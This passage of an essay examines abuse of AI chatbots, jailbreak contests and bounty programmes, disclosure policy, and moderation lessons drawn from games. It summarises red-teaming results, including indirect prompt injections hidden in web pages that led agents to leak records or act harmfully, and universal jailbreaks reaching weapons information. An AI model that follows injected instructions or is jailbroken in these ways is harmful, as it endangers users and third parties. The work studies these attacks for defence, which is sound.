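In the test most relevant to ordinary abuse, Tagliabue and colleagues took 140 saved conversations in which a user insulted, gaslit or dismissed the model, and offered the model the same choice without steering. The model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials. The abuse was detectable in the model's activity but did not produce the behaviour that steering did. The researchers caution that the button was an extreme option, and that milder effects might appear with milder choices or in longer relationships.

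Salvaggio doubts that even the internal response is about the model. An insult attacks whoever is about to speak next, whereas a user's broken arm does not, so the direction could represent the pain of the current speaker in a text. Tagliabue and colleagues concede that their results can't distinguish this from pain represented as the model's own. Salvaggio also recalls a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude answered as if it were the bridge, which nobody took as evidence that it was. This is a good objection to the steering results, since an artificially induced cry of pain proves little. It has less force against the finding that insults produce the internal response without steering. That finding is still far from showing that anyone is hurt, and the paper leaves open whether language models can be conscious.

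### What cruelty does to the user

Cameron Berg, who wrote *The Pain Axis* with two other researchers, condemned the torture chamber as "gratuitously cruel" and "corrupting". "Corrupting" refers to the effect on people, so it would apply even if models felt nothing. Hawking is sure that they feel nothing, but he also disapproves of the user. He argues that nobody else suffers but that "harmless behavior can still be revealing". He would regard someone who tortures language models in their spare time as he would someone who proudly announces that they always side with Caesar's Legion, a villainous faction in the game *Fallout: New Vegas*.

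Berg's and Hawking's views have different implications. If cruelty to a chatbot corrupts people, stopping it might protect somebody else. If it only reveals what they are already like, stopping it would remove the evidence without changing their character. Hawking's comparison also shows how unreliable that evidence may be. Players choose the villains for many reasons, including wanting to see the rest of the story, and the Character.AI user who had acted out long torture scenes as a child insisted that they meant nothing. Hawking himself says he isn't calling the creator a budding serial killer.

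The worry about corruption is most serious for gendered abuse. Microsoft presented Zo as a 21-year-old woman, and Zo's abusers typically used many misogynistic and homophobic terms. McGlynn and colleagues are concerned with more elaborate role-play, in which a user and a chatbot together simulate rape, incest or child sexual abuse. They argue that this can desensitise users, serve as a rehearsal for abusing women and girls, and make real violence seem less serious. They want the UK government to review whether the criminal law should cover it.

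McGlynn and colleagues' own review shows that the research behind this concern is thin. They found 12 studies, out of more than 2,300, that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six were about a single companion app, Replika, nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier, and only five had passed peer review. They blame researchers for failing to recognise the harm when they see it. That may be right, and it would explain why there are so few studies, but it isn't evidence that people who rehearse abuse with a chatbot are more likely to commit it.

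The opposite hypothesis is that people who act out in private behave better elsewhere. Brinkman and Grudin mention it because, if true, it would have meant less work for Zo's team, which could have tolerated more of this behavior. They add, "but we don't know that."

An older study suggests that people can keep separate standards for how they talk to machines and to other people. Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015), cited by Brinkman and Grudin, found profanity in 80 percent of exchanges with the chatbot Cleverbot and in 15 percent of instant-message conversations between people. If habits carried over freely between the two settings, the gap should be smaller. But the study compared conversations at one time, so it can't rule out a gradual change in how Cleverbot's users spoke to their friends.

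The alt-right trolls who attacked Zo also threatened Microsoft's engineers. But they probably didn't learn this from Zo, since they arrived with a political grudge against the company. Any survey that found chatbot abusers to be crueler to people than other users are would have the same problem. Berg could say the chatbot had made them crueler, and Hawking could say they already were. An experiment could test the two explanations by randomly assigning users to a chatbot that plays along with abuse or one that doesn't, then observing how both groups treat people over several months.

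## Using playful attackers as testers

The people who attacked Tay were playing a game that Microsoft had not agreed to. A contest removes this problem because the operator invites the attacks and usually provides a test version that no customer depends on. Players still get most of what they enjoy about jailbreaking. The operator has to direct them toward faults that matter and persuade them to report what they find.

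### Games and public exercises

*Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes a 1980s-style arcade machine that invites players to jailbreak one of six chatbots. (Inie also led the interviews with jailbreakers described earlier.) One task is to make a children's storyteller swear, and another is to get a car dealership's chatbot to offer a free car. The designers entered valid solutions for each task in advance, so the software can tell when a player has won. A help button shows the chatbot's instructions, which users of commercial products don't normally see.

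The designers hoped to teach people how fragile these systems are and make them more confident users. They also wanted a record of how people solve such problems, so players must agree to release their anonymous data for research. The paper reports no results from players. The scoring software detects only the failures that the designers anticipated, which limits what the game can find.

In 2023 an organisation called Learn Prompting ran HackAPrompt, a contest to get past a series of increasingly strong defences. Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* offered $37,500 in prizes. More than 3,000 people took part and sent in over 600,000 prompts, by Learn Prompting's count. The organisers extended the second edition from simple chatbots to robots and agents (AI systems that use tools to act on a user's behalf). Learn Prompting's *NEW*, a newsletter announcement, lists OpenAI as the sponsor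 and gives a $50,000 prize pool for a track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive harms.

The public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 was more varied. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with AI models, and the organisation SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 US states. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* lists some of the flaws participants found. One model discriminated against a job candidate because of caste, and another exchange produced a 28th amendment to the US Constitution, which has only 27. Cody Ho, a computer science student at Stanford, entered five times and got two of the four winning scores.

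CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) that the organisers changed the game that year. Instead of looking for one-off prompts that worked on several models, players concentrated on the process of reporting flaws in a single model. The winner's account, CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, adds that the flaws had to be ones the model card did not cover. Players therefore had to know what the developer had already admitted in that card, which describes what the model should do and where it falls short. This work sounds less fun than getting a chatbot to swear, but it is closer to what a developer needs.

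### Larger contests in 2025 and 2026

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own policies, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names. AI systems judged the entries first, and players who disagreed could appeal to human experts.

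All 22 models failed at every type of task the organisers set. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and techniques that worked on one model often worked on others. Attacks succeeded 27.1 percent of the time when players hid them in material the agent would read, such as a web page, compared with 5.7 percent when players addressed the agent directly.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up contest, which focused on hidden attacks of this kind, known as indirect prompt injections. Players had to make an agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes came at a steady rate throughout,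 so the players do not seem to have been running out of weaknesses to find.

Registration figures can overstate how many people take part in a contest. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* (b3rt0ll0 z4nn, 2025) reports that 504 people registered for a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box, but only 217 were active. Simple jailbreaks did well, but layered defences still held. Dziemian and colleagues also suspect that a small number of skilled players had a disproportionate influence on their results. Organisers who need difficult attacks may gain more by keeping a few skilled players interested than by attracting many more beginners.

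### What play finds and what it misses

Playful attackers are a cheap source of testing. The prize money was $171,800 in the Gray Swan contest, or less than ten cents per attempt, and $40,000 in the follow-up, or about fifteen cents. These figures exclude the costs of building the platform, running the models and judging entries, but paying professionals for the same number of attempts would cost far more. About 97 percent of attempts failed in both contests, which many people would find tedious if they weren't enjoying themselves.

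Players also bring different backgrounds and ideas. A developer might not think to test whether a hiring assistant discriminates by caste, but one of two thousand visitors to a conference did. This variety depends on who attends, so there is good reason to pay for students to travel. It also depends on the tasks, because a player trying to win a free car has little reason to report anything else.

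Playful attackers can easily miss dull failures. Suppose an assistant gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write in broken English. This could harm many people, but a single reply would not be much to show off, and a player would have to compare dozens of replies to notice the pattern. Professional testers with a checklist are more likely to find it than someone trying to top a leaderboard.

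Some harms take expertise to recognise. A reply about explosives may alarm a layperson but be useless for building a bomb. In June 2026 the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model for general use. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, so such disputes need a judge who knows the subject and does not work for the developer.

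Researchers also learn little from contests about how ordinary users come to harm. Most studies of red teaming use a single prompt, but the researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) stressed that effective testing should include longer, social interactions. Dziemian and colleagues gave each attack only one turn, and let players see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause. They therefore describe their success rates as an upper limit on single-turn vulnerability, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks work. A companion app that sends unwanted sexual messages would be even harder to test this way, because the user isn't attacking anything.

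### Choosing goals

An organiser has to decide what players should look for before deciding how to score it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that the instructions varied widely. Some only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a specific risk and defined every category of harm.

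To test whether instructions affect attackers' success, Feffer and colleagues rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks in total. Instructions that named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than those in between. Including examples of harm was associated with more successes, while including explicit definitions was associated with fewer. The main attacker was an AI model, so people might respond differently. Someone who knows what counts as harmful may also submit fewer but better entries, which a success rate alone would not show.

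Feffer and colleagues argue more broadly that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. If contestants are asked to elicit rude replies and find only those, the operator learns very little about other harms. A sensible organiser would first list the failures that matter most to users, including the boring ones, then turn them into tasks that people might want to attempt.

### An invented contest with 100 players

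An invented example shows the effect of payment rules. An operator has $10,000 for prizes and 100 equally skilled players, each with ten hours to spare. The contest has ten categories of harm. In the two easiest, which include swearing, a player succeeds about once an hour. In the next six, a success takes five hours on average. In the two hardest, which include revealing another customer's records, it takes 20 hours on average, though a lucky player may need much less.

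If the operator pays $10 for every success, a player earns $10 an hour in an easy category, $2 in a middle one and 50 cents in a hard one. Players who want money should therefore stay with the easy categories. They would produce about 1,000 successes and use up the whole budget, but the operator would learn nothing about the other eight categories. Many of the entries would also be near copies, because a player who finds a trick that works can earn another $10 by changing a few words.

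If the operator instead paid $1,000 only for the first success in each category, players would win the two easy prizes within the first hour or so, and everyone would have to move on to other categories. They would still have about 900 hours between them, or more than 110 for each remaining category. This is several times what even the hardest categories need on average, so the operator would very probably learn of a weakness in all ten. But it would get only one success per category, because nobody would then have a financial reason to look for a second, possibly worse weakness. At least 90 players would earn nothing, and some would probably leave early.

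A compromise is to pay $500 for the first success in a category, $250 for the second and $125 for the third, if each uses a different technique. This costs at most $8,750.

| Payment rule | What pays best | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for every success | Repeating a trick in an easy category | About 1,000 successes in two categories, many nearly identical |
| $1,000 for the first success in each category | Any category that is still open | One success in each of ten categories |
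| $500, $250 and $125 for the first three techniques in each category | Open categories, then new techniques | Up to 30 different successes, with $1,250 left for failures that fit no category |

Real contests have mixed these rules. The Gray Swan contest rewarded total successes, speed and first successes on separate leaderboards. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes bonus points for solving a level early and for solving levels that few teams solved. The second bonus has an advantage over my invented rules because it rewards hard tasks more without making the organisers guess in advance which tasks are hard.

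The example assumes that players choose their targets for the prize money. Feffer and colleagues list incentives among the ways exercises differ but did not test their effect, so it is uncertain how strongly players would respond. Many of the 28 jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed played for fun or social credit. Some players would ignore the swearing prize because swearing bores them, and others would keep attacking a closed category because they had nearly solved it.

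### Scoring by severity

Paying by category still rewards a swear word and a leaked medical record equally. Some bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws outside a contest, avoid this. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* describes one that rewards researchers according to the severity and impact of the flaws they find.

Anthropic has published a more detailed model, a draft scale for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and has four components: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 whatever its other qualities. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is out of scope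 because Anthropic publishes those instructions itself. A contest that used this scale would not pay for that, even if the jailbreaker was proud of it.

Prizes should depend on what a technique lets an attacker do, though, rather than on the whole scale. The scale also scores how easy a technique is to obtain, with full marks if it is already public and none if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense for judging how urgent a problem is, but if prizes depended on the total score, players could win more by leaking a technique before submitting it.

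### Secrecy and credit

Developers often demand secrecy in exchange for bounties. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, here a single technique that would get the model to answer all ten questions in a set about biological risks. It offered another $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but reduced the questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The company vets applicants, and those it accepts may not disclose their prompts, findings or communications.

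Vetting makes sense when a successful entry might help someone make a weapon. Permanent secrecy agreements are harder to defend. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that these agreements can prevent a researcher from warning governments or other developers, even if the same jailbreak works on those developers' models. They also complain that companies grade reports by unpublished criteria and have an incentive to play down serious findings. Both work in AI safety research and would benefit from better reporting channels, but they have some direct evidence for their complaint. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

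Secrecy is a particular problem for playful attackers because it takes away their audience. Someone who jailbreaks for social credit may prefer a thousand likes to a small chance of $25,000, especially if winning means they can never talk about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They also propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, inform every affected developer and publicly credit researchers. Computer security has had a similar organisation since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of software flaws and arranges when to publish them.

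Not every flaw needs this treatment. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and other serious security flaws, but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A contest could make the same distinction, publishing the caste discrimination promptly while keeping a working route to weapons information confidential.

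Anthropic's reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open than most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can use it without a secrecy agreement, publish after agreeing a date with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies. It pays nothing. An open channel also needs people to answer the reports. iGuRu's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from December 5, covers one researcher's complaint that Anthropic had not replied to emails about a jailbreak that still worked. A player who gets no reply may well post the technique instead.

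### Do contests train attackers?

A contest teaches people to attack AI systems, and some entrants may later use those skills to cause harm. Techniques can also spread to people who never entered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. Nothing connects this training to a contest, but the report suggests that hobbyists aren't the only people who want these skills.

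Valentim and colleagues reply that publicly shared jailbreaks let engineers close the holes. This is true of some holes, but fixes take time. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* describes how Pliny posted a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after its release in May 2024. Anyone could copy the prompt and use it until OpenAI blocked it.

Recent organisers have given a better answer by controlling what they publish. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and gave the complete data to British and American government institutes. They published only 95 successful attacks on one openly available model, none of which worked on any closed model in the contest. Checking this matters because a technique that works on one company's model may endanger users of another's.

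Careful publication addresses the spread of techniques, but players keep the skills they have learned. There is at least one encouraging case, a participant in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* who first entered a red-teaming contest in 2024 and went on to larger research projects. But this is only one case, and interviews like these tend to miss people with worse intentions.

Leaking techniques is probably a more serious risk than training attackers. Zeng and colleagues' audit showed that many people paste jailbreaks somebody else wrote, so one working prompt can equip far more attackers than a contest could train. An open contest with confidential entries seems worth the risk for most harms. The case is weaker for weapons, where a small, vetted group is safer because a single bad entrant could do enormous damage and few hobbyists could tell whether they had found anything dangerous.

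### Pliny and the fear of "more model bans"

Jailbreakers have their own views on what to publish, and these can change. In August 2025 Pliny announced on X that he had jailbroken OpenAI's new open models. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) notes that he went public even though OpenAI had just launched a $500,000 challenge inviting people to report new risks. But in July 2026, according to a news aggregator, he withheld a technique, citing a fear of "more model bans".

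He had a recent example to worry about. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed the government had learned of a possible jailbreak.

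Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. It did not give Pliny's claims about the model as the reason. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same, but still trained a new filter. The filter blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

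Pliny's stated reason fits David Myers's point that exploiters need the game to keep running. Fear of a ban gives jailbreakers a reason for restraint even if they don't expect anyone to be hurt. We can't tell from one person's reported explanation how widely others share the norm, but it does show that a prominent attacker can weigh the consequences of publishing.

This kind of restraint only partly helps a developer. A secret technique is less likely to spread, but the flaw remains until somebody reports it or finds it independently. The 2b2t players who kept their tracking flaw secret, for example, went on exploiting it. To fix a jailbreak that users are withholding, the developer has to make private reporting more attractive than silence. It can offer prompt replies, money and public credit, but it cannot promise that a government that hears about the report will leave the model available.

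## Writing and enforcing rules against abuse

Most people who jailbreak or insult an assistant are not taking part in a contest, so the provider's ordinary rules apply to them. The provider has to decide what to forbid, how to detect violations and which penalty to apply first. Game companies have made these decisions for millions of players, and some have published their results. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in showing that their moderation works.

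### What to forbid

Some game rules are very specific. *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale* (2026) reports that *Call of Duty: Infinite Warfare* names the types of cheating software it bans, from "aimbots" to "leaderboard hacks". Verbal abuse is harder to list in full, but players agree on some of it. When Riot Games let *League of Legends* players judge one another's conduct, homophobic and racial slurs were among the things they condemned most, as Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* reports. Jeffrey Lin, who led this work at Riot, told GamesIndustry.biz that players were not punishing profanity in itself.

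AI providers differ on whether harmless jailbreaking is against the rules. OpenAI's terms of use forbid bypassing its protective measures for any purpose. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbade bypassing its guardrails to produce harmful output without prior authorisation. Read literally, OpenAI's rule covers Mark Riedl's basketball forecast and Anthropic's does not. Anthropic's rule is fairer to curious users but harder to enforce, because somebody has to decide whether the output was harmful. OpenAI has been less strict in practice than its wording, since it told Metz in 2023 that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models.

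In 2026, Anthropic announced rules on abuse of models that go beyond jailbreaking. EconoTimes described them as a ban on "sustained, needless abuse" from November 12. Both adjectives are useful, because one outburst after a lost document is not sustained, and a researcher studying how a model responds to insults has a reason for typing them. But "needless" is still vague enough to worry a novelist writing cruel dialogue.

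The trolls who pretended to be in distress when talking to Zo could send an emergency crew out on a false alarm with a single conversation. It therefore makes sense to have one rule against endangering people, which a user can break with a single message, and a milder rule against abusing the assistant, which a user breaks only through repeated abuse.

### Who notices a breach

Many games depend on players to report each other, and most players don't bother. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) studied *League of Legends*, in which two teams of five compete, so an offence usually has at least four witnesses and often nine. Matches that produced a report had an average of 1.8 reports and a median of one. After Call of Duty began to monitor voice chat with software, it found that only one in five users had reported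 the behaviour the software detected (Call of Duty, 2024).

Asking players to report an offence seems to make them more likely to do so. The odds that an opponent would report a player for deliberately helping the other side were about 16 times higher if the word "report" appeared in the chat that both teams could see. Some of that difference may be due to the offence rather than the request, because people are more likely to ask for reports when somebody has behaved very badly.

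Players also misuse reports. The game *Dota 2* automatically muted players who received enough reports, and players complained that griefers used the system to silence innocent people. A Riot employee told Saudi Gazette that the company gives less weight to later reports from people who report indiscriminately.

A private chat with an assistant usually has no witnesses, so a provider has to rely almost entirely on software to detect abuse. This removes the problem of malicious reports, but it also means that no bystander can tell the provider the user was joking.

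### A jury of players

Riot tried to solve the problem of context with the Tribunal, which opened in North America and western Europe in May 2011. A player's case went to the Tribunal only after others had reported that player hundreds of times. The system selected up to five of the reported matches at random and showed reviewers the chat logs, scores and reporters' comments, with all names removed. Between 100 and 150 experienced players voted on each case. A guilty verdict could lead to a ban of a week, a few months or longer.

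Riot tried to keep the quality of these votes high. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) describes a daily limit on cases, a minimum time for each decision, and a button for skipping difficult ones. Pay was not the reviewers' main motivation. Lin told GamesIndustry.biz that about 10 percent left when Riot stopped paying them in game currency, and that the number of reviewers doubled when Riot began showing them how many toxic games they had helped prevent.

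Kwak and colleagues collected 10.9 million reports on 1.46 million players. Experienced players reviewed the evidence and pardoned 19.1 percent of the accused in North America, 15 percent in South Korea and 14 percent in western Europe, even though all of the accused had long records of complaints. Some of those pardoned may simply have been bad at the game. Riot didn't punish players for lack of skill, so an annoyed teammate had a reason to report them for something more serious, such as dying on purpose.

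Opinions about insults also varied by region. Reviewers in western Europe pardoned 9.7 percent of reports for offensive language or verbal abuse, while those in South Korea pardoned 17.1 percent. Kwak and colleagues suggest that Korean reviewers sympathised with players who berated a weak teammate. A provider with users worldwide shouldn't expect them to agree on where teasing becomes abuse.

The Tribunal data do not show whether punishment worked. The records were anonymous, so Kwak and colleagues could not follow players after a verdict.

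A provider could hardly copy the Tribunal, because showing a person's private chats to 100 strangers might do more harm than the insults in them. But it could have someone uninvolved judge several incidents together. Software could handle the obvious cases. A program that Blackburn and Kwak trained on the Tribunal's decisions could tell guilty from innocent players about 80 percent of the time. It did better where reviewers had overwhelmingly agreed, so the researchers suggest leaving borderline cases to people.

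### What 1,000 flags are worth

The harm from relying on software depends on how often its flags are wrong. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, 39.5 percent of the turns that only the word list had flagged were real cases. At that rate, a provider that banned 1,000 users on their first such flag would wrongly ban 605 of them, many for swearing in a story or pasting in someone else's text.

The share of flags that are wrong also varies widely by category. About 885 of 1,000 profanity flags would be wrong, compared with about 176 of 1,000 jailbreak flags. A provider that treats all flags alike will mostly punish people for bad language.

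Waiting for three flags helps less than it seems to, because errors tend to affect the same people. If errors were independent, all three flags would be wrong about 22 percent of the time (0.605 × 0.605 × 0.605). But a crime writer might set off the filter every day and look like a repeat offender by the end of the week.

A second check helps more. Suppose that another model or a trained reviewer reads each flagged turn in context and confirms 90 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the false alarms. Of the original 1,000 flags, about 356 real cases and 60 false alarms would remain. About 85 percent of the remaining flags would be correct, but the check would wrongly dismiss about 40 real cases. This is accurate enough for a warning, which irritates an innocent user for a few seconds, but not for closing an account that may hold a year of somebody's work.

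### Explanations and warnings

Riot found that most toxicity came from ordinary players who were having a bad day. The 1 percent of players who were consistently toxic produced only about 5 percent of it, although Riot had expected a few trolls to cause most of the trouble. Banning every habitual offender would therefore have barely reduced the toxicity in the game.

Riot looked for ways to change players' behaviour instead. Players often did not know why Riot had banned them, and many carried on as before when they came back. When Riot told them only what kind of offence they had committed, 50 percent avoided another punishable offence for the next three months. When it also sent a "reform card" with the offending chat and the Tribunal's judgement, the figure rose to 70 percent. These cards could take up to a month to arrive. Riot then automated the process, and the figure reached 92 percent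 when feedback came within five to ten minutes of an offence. According to PC Gamer's *League of Legends introduces automated 'player reform' system*, staff planned to check the first few thousand automated cases themselves.

These results are plausible, but they come from Riot itself. Scientific American quotes Jamie Madigan, who writes about the psychology of gamers, saying the system seems to work well "if the numbers they put out there are correct". The three groups also received their penalties at different times, so other changes to the game may have contributed to the results. A player who quits or starts a second account could also look reformed.

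More recent evidence comes from voice chat. According to Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025), Activision has issued more than 8 million warnings as a first step and 8.3 million stronger penalties in *Black Ops 6* and *Warzone* since the former came out in October 2024. The report also states that repeat offences fell by 43 percent in one game and 38 percent in the other. According to Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024), 80 percent of players penalised for voice chat did not reoffend. None of these figures includes a comparison group of unpunished offenders, so some of the players might have calmed down anyway.

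Modulate, which sells the ToxMod software that Activision uses to detect abusive speech, compared players with and without moderation in *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation*. About half of the offences in the moderated group were by first-time offenders, which supports Riot's finding that habitual trolls are only part of the problem. *Hearing the Problem* (2025), a teaching case from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, repeats early figures from Modulate and Activision without independently evaluating them. According to these figures, exposure to severe voice abuse fell by about half and retention rose by 28 percent among players in moderated games.

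Modulate's *Voice Moderation in Among Us 3D* offers the most useful comparison for choosing a first penalty. Until October 2025, the game's operator gave first offenders a one-day ban. It then switched to a warning that named the type of offence, followed by increasingly long mutes and finally a ban. In the four weeks before the switch, 61 percent of penalised players did not offend again, while in the four weeks after it, 66 percent stopped after one warning. Time lost to bans and mutes fell by 97.5 percent.

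The evidence is consistent with warnings working about as well as short bans, and they harm innocent people much less. It does not show that warnings deter people better. A special event brought in extra players during October, and anyone who came for the event and then left would count as having stopped. On the other hand, players under the old system could not reoffend during their one-day bans, which should have made bans look better. The share of players who heard something abusive on a given day stayed at about 57.5 percent. Modulate also treats a drop in appeals to zero as a sign of fairness, but few people would bother to appeal against a warning.

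A warning from software may work better than one from a person. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of Reddit, found that users complied more often after a bot removed their posts than after a human moderator did. The researchers think people take an automated notice less personally. But for the most serious violations, moderation could make users post less without getting them to follow the rules.

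### Zo's timeouts and the six-day attack

Zo provides some evidence of how sanctions affect a chatbot's users, and it is less encouraging. Timeouts usually made raging users angrier. Unlike Riot's reform cards, Zo's automatic blocks gave a canned reply meant to change the subject, so a user might never learn which rule they had broken, or that there was one. A clear explanation might have helped some users who were merely annoyed, but it seems unlikely to have helped those who kept cursing at a bot that had stopped answering.

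Trolls learned to avoid the blocks. The team's index of trigger words and phrases grew to more than 100,000 entries, and many ordinary words, such as "weed", were objectionable only in some conversations. Brinkman and Grudin reproduce a 4chan post in which the attackers shared what they had learned about Zo's defences. They were still recommending two tricks that they knew Microsoft's team had discovered.

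During the six-day attack on Zo, about 900 attackers averaged roughly 220 messages each, or 37 a day, which a friendly and talkative user might also send. The attack would therefore have been hard to spot by checking accounts one by one, and the team found it by monitoring all users' messages together. Timeouts for individual attackers would have done little, since hundreds of others could carry on with the same idea.

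### When Claude ends a conversation

Anthropic's conversation-ending feature resembles a timeout but punishes the user less. The company introduced it in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as a last resort against severe abuse. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send more messages in it but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message. Anthropic told Claude not to use the feature when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

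Anthropic presented the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare, so it can serve its purpose without reforming anyone. It is a very mild sanction. Ending the chat may be enough to stop somebody who has lost their temper, but a person who enjoys the abuse can open another one. A big advantage is that mistakes do little harm, because an innocent user can't continue that conversation but keeps the account.

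The new rules on abuse could have more serious consequences if Anthropic enforces them against accounts as well as single chats. Anthropic would then need much better evidence than Claude needs to leave a conversation. If Claude repeatedly ends a user's chats, a reviewer could reasonably look at the account, but Anthropic shouldn't ban it automatically, because Claude may wrongly end a novelist's chat one day and make the same error the next.

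### Appeals and good-faith testers

Users can't appeal effectively if they don't know what they are appealing against, so the notice should quote the message and name the rule, as Riot's reform cards did. Somebody who did not make the first decision should read the appeal. Marchoude, in *Phroxzon encourages players to report bad behavior*, reports that Riot kept its newer penalties for sabotage lighter while it checked for false positives, and that it intended to reverse mistakes promptly.

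Appeals take up staff time, and some are abusive. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a form that banned users had to fill in before a human moderator dealt with their appeal. Moderators and users exchanged messages in 84 cases with the form and 162 without it. Users who completed the form were not significantly more toxic to moderators afterwards. A short form seems a reasonable way to save staff time, though it may put off people with a good case who write badly or have little hope of success.

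Good-faith testers especially need appeals because their messages can look just like an attack. A provider can't rely on a user's claim to be a safety researcher, since anyone can make it. Prior authorisation is better evidence, and Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's vetted bounties use it to separate testers from other users. But it excludes hobbyists who find a serious flaw by accident.

The provider could also protect people who report the flaws they find. It might promise not to penalise anyone who tests only their own account, involves no other person's data, stops once the flaw is clear, and reports it within a week or so in enough detail for staff to reproduce it. This test depends on what the person did rather than what they claimed in the chat. The operator of *Ultima Online* drew a similar distinction when it said it had banned the killer of Lord British for exploiting bugs without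 reporting them.

Such a promise needs limits. A user who extracts working instructions for a weapon and posts them online should not escape a penalty by emailing the provider the same evening. Users also should not have to report every harmless jailbreak to avoid punishment, because the provider would then receive thousands of reports about trivial outputs such as basketball forecasts.

### People who sell uncensored AI

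Rules for hobbyists do little about people who sell AI for crime. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a service that the security company Sophos found on a hacking forum in August 2026. Its seller advertised it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, for $35 to $75 a month, though the service's website listed prices from $22 to about $47. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer and received source code, which Sophos did not run.

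The seller claimed to have built the model, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is a version of Alibaba's openly available Qwen. If so, the service is more dependable for criminals than a jailbreak, because a mainstream provider can close a jailbreak but cannot patch someone else's copy of an open model. Luciferus appeals commercially because it does not refuse requests, whereas the jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed enjoyed getting past refusals.

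A customer of Luciferus may never open an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, so banning more hobbyists would not affect them. Sanctions have to reach the seller through the police, the website's host or its payment processor. AI providers can help when a service secretly runs on their models. Sophos notes that many such services consist of special instructions or software wrapped around an existing model. If that model belongs to a mainstream provider, the seller needs accounts to use it, and closing them could cut off many customers at once.

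### A graduated scheme

*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reports interviews in which participants criticised platforms for giving every offender the same penalty. They considered this too harsh to reform people who mean well and too lenient to deter those who keep offending. Penalties that increase with repeated offences give users a chance to change, and if a user ignores several chances, the provider has better evidence of their intent.

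The following scheme is one way to apply the evidence to an assistant.

| Situation | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
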